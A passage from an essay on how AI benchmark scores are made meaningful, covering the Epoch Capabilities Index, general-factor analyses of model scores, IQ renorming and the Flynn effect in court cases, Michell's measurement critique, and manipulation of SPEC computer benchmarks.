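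Models may change so quickly that any such sample is out of date before a test is ready. Sühr and colleagues think the field might then need methods that don't require a defined population, though they don't provide any. Testers have some advantages over psychologists. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times without earlier attempts affecting its answers, change one detail at a time, or give every model the same practice beforehand, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

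Researchers also need to find properties worth measuring. Anxiety and trust may mean nothing in a language model, and models may differ from one another in ways that people don't. Two plausible candidates are a model's bias toward one end of a scale and its dependence on common wording. Researchers can define both without assuming that a model resembles a person, and can measure both again in later models. They would still have to show that either one predicts something users care about.

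## The Epoch Capabilities Index: scoring models without a reference population

When Martínez compared GPT-4's bar-exam score with different groups of people, its percentile ranged from below the 50th to about the 90th. It was at least clear who belonged to each group. To compare a model with other models, someone has to decide which models to include, and according to the argument from missing norms, there is no good way to decide.

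Part of the problem is that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, as Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns adds that the set of models changes too fast for researchers to find stable patterns in it, and that a model's size, which its developer chooses, strongly affects most of its scores. Models are also related to one another because, as Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, developers design each model to improve on earlier ones and train them all on overlapping collections of internet text.

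These relationships can distort a percentile badly. Suppose a leaderboard lists 100 models, and 60 of them are variants of one open-weight model that all score about 50%. Of the other 40, ten score below 55%. A new model that scores 55% beats 70 of the 100, which puts it at the 70th percentile. If we count the 60 variants as one model, it beats 11 of 41 and drops to the 27th percentile.

Researchers face this choice in practice. Kearns describes how Ilić and Gignac cut a leaderboard of 3,862 models to 591 for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They removed redundant models partly with clustering software and partly by their own judgment.

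### Scores that need no population

The American psychologist Robert Glaser described a way around such problems in *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes* (1963), which was about schools. A norm-referenced score, such as "types faster than 80% of the class", places a student relative to other students. A criterion-referenced score, such as "types 60 words a minute", compares the student's performance with a described standard, so it would mean the same if nobody else could type.

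A benchmark score resembles the second kind, because 80% on a set of coding tasks describes performance on those tasks. But it isn't directly comparable with a score on another test, and new models soon saturate older tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale.

### How the index links tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. The paper came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded it. It gives each model a single capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is

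score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped logistic curve toward 100%. The curve is steeper when the tasks vary less in difficulty, because a model then tends to solve nearly all of them or nearly none.

METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measured task length in human working time. Ho and colleagues had no outside measure of difficulty, so they inferred it from the scores. Capability in their equation is a latent ability, meaning that it can't be observed directly and is also inferred from the scores. Their software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible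 model-benchmark pairings.

A small example shows how the method fills in missing scores. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 88% on A and 12% on B. On the curve, 88% means X is about 2 units above A's difficulty, and 12% means it is about 2 units below B's, so B is about 4 units harder than A. A later model, Y, takes only B and scores 50%. Its capability therefore equals B's difficulty, which is about 2 units above X. The curve predicts Y would score about 98% on A.

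The method can compare models that have no test in common. If an older model, W, took only A and scored 50%, it is about 4 units below Y. This comparison depends entirely on X. Suppose X had seen some of A's answers in training and would otherwise have scored 73%. Then X is really only 1 unit above A, B is 3 units harder than A, and W is 3 units below Y instead of 4.

More linking models make such errors less damaging, and Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model in the index. The method fails without enough links. Anthropic built its own version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a page about Epoch AI on Hugo Bowne's website, Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two datasets. Linking also requires someone to run the new tests on old models before companies withdraw those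 models.

### What the values mean and how they move

In Ho and colleagues' units, GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.65. For convenience, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists values for models released up to September 2025, along with their scores on individual tests, including OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for US high-school students, and the much harder FrontierMath.

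| Model | Index | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 1% | Not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with reasoning) | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 143.5 | 82% | 17% |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 149.6 | 91% | 27% |

The test scores give the index a meaning that does not depend on a percentile. A model with an index of about 140 can be expected to solve around 70% of the competition problems and fewer than one in ten of the FrontierMath problems. This relationship holds only on average. For example, o3 has a higher index than o4-mini but solved fewer FrontierMath problems.

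Small differences in the index mean little. GPT-5 had an index of 150.0 with medium reasoning and 149.6 with high reasoning, although the high setting did better on both tests in the table. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 are further apart, at 125.7 and 122.2. By September 2026, Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed an index of 167.

Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. OpenAI's o1 scored about 140.7 in the early table. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at 142.3, and a later Epoch AI table puts it at 142.7. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart, so o1 has moved by up to a tenth of that distance. A change in how the index is calculated may explain part of the shift. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports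 that the index now uses each model's strongest result across all settings, instead of rating the settings separately.

### The checks that Ho and colleagues ran

The choice of benchmarks could affect the index as much as new data does. In the main analysis, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend, but it cannot rule out a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

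They also looked for signs of optimization pressure by estimating capabilities once from nine benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published results, and again from ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. But a test with only 19 benchmarks could miss a moderate effect, and a developer can train a model for a type of task without publishing a score on it.

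Another weakness is that the method uses total scores instead of results on individual questions. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice as much, even though the questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues chose total scores because nothing more detailed is available for many benchmarks.

### Why equal steps on the index may not be equal gains

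The index's zero and unit are conventions. The equation predicts the same scores if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because the zero is arbitrary, an index of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than an index of 130.

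Epoch AI makes a stronger claim about the size of the steps. It describes the scale as linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The benchmark scores cannot establish this. Take tests with a slope of 1, and replace each capability with *a* = e^*C* and each difficulty with *d* = e^*D*. The equation becomes

score = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

Both versions predict the same scores. In the first, the best models gain 0.55 units every year, so the trend is a straight line. In the second, they become about 1.7 times as capable every year, so the trend curves upward. The straight line is therefore not evidence that the scale's intervals are equal.

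A defender could prefer the first scale because its unit has a consistent meaning. On any test with a slope of 1, each unit multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.7. That is a reasonable definition of an equal step, but the data don't support it over others. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the scores about equally well. The two curves can give very different sizes for the same improvement. Suppose one model raises its score on a test from 50% to 70% and another from 90% to 98%. The second gain is twice as large as the first under the S-shaped curve, but less than half as large under the straight line.

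This uncertainty affects claims about whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A scale that compressed the upper range would show a smaller increase or none. Even on the scale they used, their detection method was unreliable, because it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

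The paper also reports that GPT-5 scored about 1 unit above GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 above GPT-3, although many people found the later jump less impressive. This is awkward for a scale on which equal steps are supposed to be equally impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had grown used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and warn that they had little data on the older models.

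### Do models have one general ability?

The index gives each model a single number, which makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac found this pattern. In Kearns's summary of their work, one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The two researchers had expected models to have several distinct abilities, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but could not make that theory fit the data.

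Newer studies have similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests.

This doesn't show that models have something like general intelligence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies the same kind of analysis, calls the analogy with human test-takers mathematical rather than cognitive. Part of the pattern comes from mixing old and new models, since the old ones are worse at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

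Shared training could explain much of the rest. Suppose coding and law are unrelated skills, which a model learns from different parts of its training text. A rich developer trains a large model on a lot of both, and a poor developer trains a small one on less of both. The large model will score higher on both coding and law, so the scores will rise together even if extra training in coding does nothing for a model's knowledge of law. Psychologists have debated a similar possibility in people since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson argued that test scores can correlate because the tests draw on overlapping processes, with no single ability behind them.

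Kearns offers some evidence for this kind of explanation. A statistical model that treated size separately from ability fitted a large set of scores better than the standard method did, and the dominant factor disappeared. But size can't be the full explanation, because it accounted for only about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

For someone who uses the index to predict scores, the cause of the correlation matters less than whether it will last. If developers begin to specialize their models, one number will describe them less well. There are already exceptions. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. In Epoch AI's early table, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has a lower index than Llama 2-70B (113.6 against 116.8) but solved 84% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with Llama's 70%.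 Krakauer found that the general factor's share fell to 64% among models released after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may receive a low index, and publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

### Rasch's case for doing without a sample

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch argued in *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests* (1960) that researchers can compare the difficulty of two questions without knowing anything about the people who answer them. This is the most ambitious claim made for this family of methods. If it holds for AI models, testers can build a scale without a representative sample of them.

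His equation is the one above with a slope of 1, applied to single questions. Suppose that question 2 is 2 units harder than question 1. For a model of capability *C*, the odds of solving them are e^(*C* − *D*₁) and e^(*C* − *D*₂). Now consider only the models that solve exactly one of the two. The chance of solving just the first, divided by the chance of solving just the second, is

e^(*C* − *D*₁) / e^(*C* − *D*₂) = e^(*D*₂ − *D*₁) = e² ≈ 7.4

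The capability *C* cancels out, so among models that solve exactly one of the two questions, about 88% will have solved the easier one, whether the models are weak or strong. A tester could estimate the difficulty gap from an unrepresentative collection of models, but would need more of them if nearly all solved both questions or neither.

The result holds only if one ability accounts for success on both questions and a model's answer to one doesn't affect its answer to the other. Each question must also work the same way in every model, a condition called measurement invariance. Contamination violates this condition because a hard question becomes easy for models that have seen the answer. If those models belong to one large family, the question's estimated difficulty again depends on how many of the family's models are in the sample.

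Rasch's equation also requires every question to have the same slope, but the Epoch index lets slopes differ between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have a difficulty of 0 but slopes of 1 and 2. A model with a capability of −1 scores 27% on the first and 12% on the second, while a model with a capability of 1 scores 73% and 88%. The second benchmark is harder for the weaker model and easier for the stronger one, so which benchmark is harder depends on the model. Letting slopes differ makes the index fit real benchmarks better, but Rasch's argument no longer applies to it directly.

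### How much of the argument the index answers

According to the argument from missing norms, there is no reference population against which a model's score can be high or low. The index is a good reply to this part of the skeptical case. Once researchers have estimated the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, they can place a new model on the scale by giving it a few of the tests, without knowing what share of models it beats. They can then roughly predict how it will do on the other tests.

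The index still needs other models, because it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from their scores. These models don't have to be a representative sample, but they need to cover a wide range of capability and have different weaknesses. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models do well on them yet. If most of the models share a weakness, the index will count that weakness as part of the benchmark's difficulty.

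Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The error bars in Ho and colleagues' paper show how far one model's estimate can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse, but not how much the index would change if a different set of companies had built the models.

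## The Flynn effect: how intelligence tests handle a moving average

Unlike AI testers, psychologists who write intelligence tests have a reference population from which they can draw a representative sample. In the 1980s, researchers realized that this population's average score had been rising for decades. Test publishers deal with the rise by testing a new sample every 10 to 25 years and resetting the scale, which is called renorming. AI scores are rising too, so renorming is an obvious method for AI testers to consider.

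### How psychologists set an IQ scale

A raw score on an intelligence test is a number of points. In the simplest case, the publisher converts it to an IQ with this formula:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (*x* − *m*)/*s*

Here *x* is the person's raw score, *m* is the average raw score in a representative sample of people the same age, and *s* is the sample's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread. The formula gives the sample an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2.3% score below 70.

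An IQ compares a person with people of the same age in the sample the publisher tested. If everyone later does better, people who take the old test will average more than 100.

### How Flynn found the rise

James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed this in the test publishers' manuals. To show that a new test agreed with its predecessor, each manual reported the scores of people who had taken both. Flynn recalls in *Searching for Justice* that people always scored higher on the older test. Children who averaged 100 on a test with norms from 1972 averaged 108 on the version with norms from 1947–48. The later sample had set a higher standard, so the same children scored lower against it.

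In 1984 Flynn published an analysis of 73 such studies, with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. White Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suspected that better schooling explained part of the gain, and suggested checking scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns that depends little on what schools teach. Both men expected little or no rise in those scores.

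Flynn's 1987 paper covered 14 countries and found the largest gains on exactly that kind of test. Some of the best data came from military testing of nearly all young men in the Netherlands, Israel, Norway and Belgium, whose combined results rose by about 6 points a decade. By 1999 Flynn gave these approximate gains for different tests:

| Type of test | Gain in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 18 points |
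| Wechsler and Stanford-Binet, the standard general tests | 9 to 18 points |
| Purely verbal tests | 9 points |
| Arithmetic, general information and vocabulary (English-speaking countries) | Small or none |

Larger studies confirmed the rise, which became known as the Flynn effect. Human Progress describes a 2015 analysis that found a gain of about 30 points in a century. The analysis covered 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million participants.

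The rise has not continued everywhere. Hoagies' Gifted, a website about gifted education, cites Scandinavian research from 2004 and 2005 that suggested scores had plateaued, and later Norwegian data showed scores falling among men born after the mid-1970s. In German-speaking countries, scores on Raven's matrices stagnated between 2001 and 2011 and then rose again. Scores rose by about 0.3 points a year over much of the twentieth century, but that rate may not hold for a particular country or decade.

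### Renorming step by step

1. The publisher replaces questions that have dated or become too easy, and tries out new ones.
2. It recruits a sample that matches the current population in age, sex, education and other characteristics.
3. It gives the sample the revised test and calculates a new average and standard deviation for each age group.
4. Some people take both the old and the new version. As *Rising Scores on IQ tests* explains, this is the only way to compare the difficulty of the two, because the publisher scores each version against its own sample.
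5. Examiners switch to the new test and its tables.

Suppose the average raw score was 50 in the old sample, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone with a raw score of 32 has an IQ of 73. Over the next 20 years, the population gains 6 IQ points, which raises the average raw score to 54. The same person, giving the same answers, now has an IQ of 100 + 15 × (32 − 54)/10, or 67, because other people have improved.

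Renorming also changes how many people fall below a fixed cutoff. Just before renorming, the population averages 106 on the old norms, and about 0.8% of people score below 70. Just afterward, 2.3% do. If a school system gave special help to children scoring below 70, nearly three times as many would qualify after renorming, even though the children's abilities had not changed.

### A fixed threshold on a moving scale

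In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability. It left the states to decide who qualifies (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Alabama, for example, requires an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties with everyday skills, and evidence that both began before age 18. A defendant who scores 73 on 20-year-old norms would score about 67 on current ones, so the age of a test's norms can affect whether a state may execute him.

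Courts have disagreed about whether to make this correction. In *Walker v. True* (2005), a federal appeals court sent a Virginia case back because the lower court had refused to consider evidence about the Flynn effect. The same year, in *Bowling v. Commonwealth*, Kentucky's highest court held that the state's limit of 70 did not allow such an adjustment. A Texas court took a middle position in *Ex parte Cathey* (2014), allowing judges to treat old norms as a reason to doubt a score but not to subtract points from it.

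The case for correcting scores is that psychologists define intellectual disability partly by how far a person scores below the population's average, and old norms give the wrong average. Without a correction, two defendants with the same ability could receive scores 6 points apart because their examiners used different editions of a test.

Opponents reply that an average rise across thousands of people may not apply to one defendant. The correction also depends on how fast the average rose. A score of 73 on norms 20 years old falls to 70 only if the average has risen by at least 0.15 points a year. At 0.1 points a year, the corrected score would be 71. Pooled studies have found no significant difference in the rise between people of high and low ability, which supports using the usual rate near the threshold. But that rate may be wrong for a period in which scores had stopped rising. Directly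 comparing the two editions around the date of the test would give better evidence than subtracting a standard amount.

The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), it required courts to consider a test's standard error, which estimates how much a person's score would vary by chance. A score of 72 with a standard error of 3 gives a range of 69 to 75. Old norms can shift a score by twice that error, and repeating the test doesn't reveal the shift.

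*Hamm v. Smith* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests over about 35 years. The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should combine several scores, but dismissed the case in May 2026 without doing so. The dismissal left in place a ruling that Alabama could not execute him. None of the justices' opinions discusses the Flynn effect.

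In a dissent, Justice Alito recommended methods such as taking the median, which for Smith is 74. He defined a person's "true" IQ as the average score over a long run of repeated tests. That definition captures reliability, but it doesn't correct for outdated norms. If every test had norms 20 years old, the average would be about 6 points too high at Flynn's rate, however many tests the person took. In a passage that only Justice Thomas joined, Alito also relied on a psychiatrist's claim that there is "no reason why" a score would overestimate someone's intelligence, although outdated norms are one such reason.

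### Whether people became more intelligent

Renorming keeps each person's standing up to date but doesn't explain why the average rose. Flynn doubted that intelligence itself had risen so much. He estimated that at least 70% of late nineteenth-century Britons would have had an IQ below 75 on Raven's matrices by late twentieth-century standards. Jensen had written that people at that level could be keen baseball fans and still be vague about the rules, and Flynn questioned whether most Victorians had really been unable to understand cricket.

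Flynn imagined a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 in 1952. She would have been brighter than 75% of her older students that year, but only 25% by 1982. Flynn thought Dutch teachers would have noticed such a change. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, he wrote that either children had become far brighter than their parents or IQ tests were, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence.

Average scores cannot settle this because, as Beaujean (2014) points out, comparing them over time assumes that the tests measure the same construct in the same way in each generation. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) tested that assumption in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* They compared earlier and later groups of Dutch adults, Dutch high-school students, Dutch children, Danish conscripts and Estonian children. The time between the earlier and later groups ranged from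 about ten years to more than 60.

Most intelligence tests consist of several subtests, such as vocabulary and pattern puzzles. The usual model gives each subtest a constant and a loading, just as it does for each statement in a personality test. If a later generation differs only in ability, its gain on each subtest should be proportional to that subtest's loading.

Suppose one ability drives two subtests, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, and it rises by 10 units. Average scores should then rise by 8 and 6 points. If they rise by 16 and 2 instead, no single increase in ability can explain both gains. The constant for at least one subtest must also have changed, so people of equal ability in the two generations would score differently on it.

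Wicherts and colleagues first fitted the same pattern of abilities and subtests to both generations, then required the loadings to match, and finally the constants. Measurement invariance did not hold, because some subtests favored one generation over the other at the same level of ability. The researchers concluded that the gains were not simply increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

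Part of the rise could still be a real gain in ability, especially on the subtests that passed. It could also come from greater familiarity with abstract puzzles or more willingness to guess on timed tests. The result doesn't make IQ scores useless for comparing people tested at the same time. Graham (2001) notes that the Flynn effect makes it hard to compare scores over time but is little evidence about validity within one period.

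### What renorming would lose in AI

Renorming would often remove the information that people want from AI tests. Suppose testers measured how well models break into simulated computer networks and set the average score of current models to 100 every year. If the average success rate rose from 10% to 60%, the average score would still be 100. That score would be enough for a buyer choosing among this year's models, but a regulator worried about attacks would need to know that the success rate had risen to 60%.

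Psychologists keep some of this information because some people take both versions of a test, and their scores connect the old scale to the new one. Flynn's 14-point estimate depends on such scores. AI testers can run old models on both versions in the same way while those models remain available, and the Epoch index already links tests without a reference population.

Linking two tests can show how scores changed, but Wicherts and colleagues show that the change can be read as a gain in ability only if the tests work the same way in both generations. Language models have already failed one check of this kind. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead over older ones, at equal computing power, nearly vanished once all of them had practiced the task. With records of individual answers from models of different years, testers could look for such failures question by question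 and link the tests using the questions that pass.

IQ test publishers also have far more time to renorm than AI testers would. At 0.3 points a year, the average IQ takes 50 years to rise by one standard deviation. Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* dates the main Wechsler test for children to 1949 and its revisions to 1974, 1991, 2003 and 2014. At Flynn's rate, the norms would have drifted by about 3 to 8 points between revisions. In AI, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from above 50% to above 70% in about a year. A norm that took a year to collect would be badly out of date by the time it was ready, even if testers could agree on which models to sample.

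### Michell's objection that psychology never found a quantity

Defending AI evaluation by pointing to psychology assumes that psychologists succeeded in measuring something. The psychologist Joel Michell disputes this in *Measurement in Psychology* (1999), arguing that psychologists never showed that attributes such as intelligence are quantities, meaning that they come in amounts that can be added and compared as ratios. Length is a quantity because the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their separate lengths. Whether intelligence has a similar structure is a question of fact, and people could differ in intelligence only by rank.

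Michell says that psychologists skipped this question. Many adopted the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as the assignment of numbers according to a rule. Counting the right answers on a test meets that definition even if the answers don't reflect anything that comes in amounts. In Michell's view, renorming and linking are careful operations on numbers that may represent only a rank order.

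He does not claim that the question is unanswerable. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to find evidence that an attribute is a quantity without laying objects end to end. Suppose success on a question depends on ability minus difficulty. Model A solves medium questions more often than model B solves easy ones, so A's lead in ability over B is larger than the gap in difficulty between easy and medium. B solves hard questions more often than model C solves medium ones, so B's lead over C is larger than the gap between medium and hard. If these gaps add up as quantities do, A must solve hard questions more often than C solves easy ones. If it doesn't, and chance can't explain the result, the attribute fails the test.

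Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004). They argued that statistical models of latent ability already contain the hypothesis that ability is a quantity, so researchers test it whenever they check whether a model fits the answers. This answers the charge that psychologists cannot test the hypothesis. But a good fit is weak evidence if a rival model fits about equally well, as a straight line did with the scores behind the Epoch index.

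A second reply is that scientists also used thermometer scales before they could show that differences between readings represented amounts, so psychologists could have been right to begin without proof. Michell can answer that physicists eventually supplied the proof, while psychologists have had more than a century to do so and have mostly carried on without it.

If Michell is right, intelligence testing is a much weaker precedent than defenders of AI evaluation need. It would show that a field can rank people consistently, keep the ranking current and make useful predictions from it without measuring an amount of anything. The fact that psychologists face the same obstacle would not help the defenders, because neither field would have overcome it.

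AI testers are better placed than psychologists to run Luce and Tukey's test, because they can repeat each question on a fixed model until they have a precise success rate. They could sensibly start with a narrow skill, since a mixture of unrelated skills could fail the test even if each skill was a quantity.

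## SPEC and MLPerf: how computer speed tests lived with manipulation

Michell's objection to psychology does not apply to computer speed tests, because time is a quantity. But fast results sell computers, so manufacturers have spent decades looking for ways to do well on the tests.

### From artificial programs to real ones

In 1976 Harold Curnow and Brian Wichmann of Britain's National Physical Laboratory published Whetstone, a small program that produced no useful output. It performed operations in roughly the proportions typical of scientific software, so a computer's speed on Whetstone was supposed to indicate its speed on real work. Reinhold Weicker's Dhrystone (1984) did the same for software that mainly handles whole numbers and text.

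Such programs are easy to exploit. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a good compiler leaves out any work that doesn't affect the output. The benchmarking guide from SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, gives the example of a test that runs a loop a billion times and never prints a result. A compiler can skip the loop, which makes the test appear to run a billion times faster. A small program also spends most of its time in a few lines, so anyone who finds a quicker way to run those lines can raise the whole score.

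Representatives of the computer industry founded SPEC as a nonprofit in 1988, and it chose to test computers with real programs. *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a 1992 trade report by Case, describes the original suite of October 1989, which had ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. SPEC wanted to replace "VAX MIPS", a popular measure of workstation speed whose test programs nobody had properly standardized.

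### How a SPEC score works

For each program, the tester divides the running time on a fixed reference machine by the running time on the computer being tested. In one of SPEC's examples, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello. The computer being tested took about 2,956 seconds, so its ratio is 12.7. Testers run each program three times and use the median, or twice and use the slower time.

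The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios *r* for all *n* programs:

score = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a suite has ten programs, and a company makes one of them run ten times as fast. The score rises by about 26%, because it is multiplied by the tenth root of 10. If every ratio had been 1 before the change, an ordinary average would have risen by 90%.

The geometric mean also stops the choice of reference machine from affecting comparisons. Suppose two machines run two programs:

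| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Program 2 | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |

With A as the reference, B's ratios are 0.5 and 4. Their ordinary average is 2.25, so B looks more than twice as fast. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 2 and 0.25. Their ordinary average is about 1.13, so A looks faster. With the geometric mean, B is 1.41 times as fast as A whichever machine is the reference.

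But someone who runs each program once will wait 50 seconds with A and 30 with B, which makes B 1.67 times as fast for that job. By convention, SPEC's score gives equal credit for the same proportional gain on any program, however long the program takes. A company can therefore concentrate on whichever program is easiest to speed up.

### The matrix300 episode

One program in the 1989 suite, matrix300, multiplied large tables of numbers. It was a small piece of code that ran for a long time, and it had the same weakness as the old artificial programs. The calculation uses the same numbers repeatedly, and fetching them from main memory is slow. KAP, a tool from Kuck & Associates, rewrote the code to work on blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fast cache memory. According to Case, this could improve the matrix300 ratio by a factor of five or more.

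Under SPEC's formula, a fivefold speedup on one program raised a ten-program score by 17%. From December 1991, SPEC also had an official score for the six programs that mainly did floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers), and the same speedup on one of them raised that score by 31%.

Case calls KAP's method legitimate and useful in many cases. However, few real programs gained as much from it as matrix300 did, so the score overstated the benefit to customers. Some testers also used special compiler settings for matrix300. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, compares two compilers on the same IBM workstation. The better results on matrix300 and the similar program nasa7 came from settings that the testers did not use for the other eight programs.

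Another fault of Matrix300 was that its input numbers were written into the program, so an aggressive compiler could do most of the calculation before the test began.

SPEC introduced replacement suites in January 1992. They left out matrix300 and read all their input from disk. The floating-point suite now had 14 programs, so a fivefold gain on one of them raised the score by only 12%. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on the new floating-point suite than on the old one, and Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored 17% lower. Losing matrix300 doesn't explain the whole difference, since nine of the 14 programs were new. But such unequal drops can reverse a ranking. If one machine led another by 30%, and its score then fell by 40% while its rival's fell by 17%, it would trail by about 6%.

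Case also found that manufacturers were still quoting the old scores in September 1992, because they were usually higher.

### The 2024 ruling on Intel's compiler

In February 2024 SPEC added a note to many results from its CPU 2017 suites, including one from April 2023 (SPEC, 2023). Computer makers had obtained these results with an Intel compiler, mostly in versions from 2022. SPEC ruled in the note that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up a single program, xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimization, but it left the old ones in its database for historical reference.

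These counts of the affected results come from journalists. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported well over 2,000. The next day, its *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reported over 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reported more than 2,600.

The follow-up article compared a server that used the older compiler with one that had a newer, faster Intel processor and a compiler without the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways too, but the slower xalancbmk result is hard to explain without the difference in compilers.

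The effect on overall scores was modest. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* cites Michael Larabel of the hardware site Phoronix, who estimated the gain at 9% for speed scores and about 4% for throughput scores. Under the formula, raising a ten-program score by 9% through xalancbmk alone would require it to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰), and a 4% gain would require it to run about 1.5 times as fast.

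SPEC based its decision on rule 1.4 for CPU 2017, under which it treats a published result as a claim that the methods behind it improve performance for a wider class of programs than SPEC's own suites. SPEC acknowledges in the rules that an optimization that happens to help its programs is sometimes hard to distinguish from one that targets only them. TechSpot called Intel's optimization cheating, but SPEC did not mention intent in its note.

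By the time of the ruling, Intel had already removed the optimization from a newer compiler, and customers may have bought servers based on the affected scores.

The rules for SPEC's 2026 suites are more explicit. SPEC now bans "benchmark specials", methods tuned so narrowly to one of its programs that they would not reasonably help real software written independently. A method is a special if, for example, it recognizes a SPEC program by name or depends on information that could only have come from such a program. A method is not a special if it speeds up part of at least one independent real program by more than 1.75%, based on median times from ten runs with the method on and ten with it off. If there is evidence for both conclusions, or neither can be shown, the committee uses looser criteria.

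The 1.75% test is objective but lenient. A method that made a SPEC program 50% faster and one other program 2% faster could pass, unless someone showed that it depended on advance knowledge of the SPEC program. If it passed, the score would overstate the benefit to most customers.

### How competitors check each other

SPEC also limits special treatment by having two scores. For the compulsory base score, the tester compiles every program in a suite with a common set of optimizations. For the optional peak score, the tester may choose different ones for each program. Special settings for matrix300 alone would not be allowed in a base score today, although a compiler could still recognize a particular program from its code and treat it differently.

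Testers must also disclose everything that affects performance and use parts that customers can obtain. A company therefore can't use an unreleased compiler unless it labels the result an estimate. SPEC requires companies to include the base score in public comparisons, so they can't quote only the more flattering peak score.

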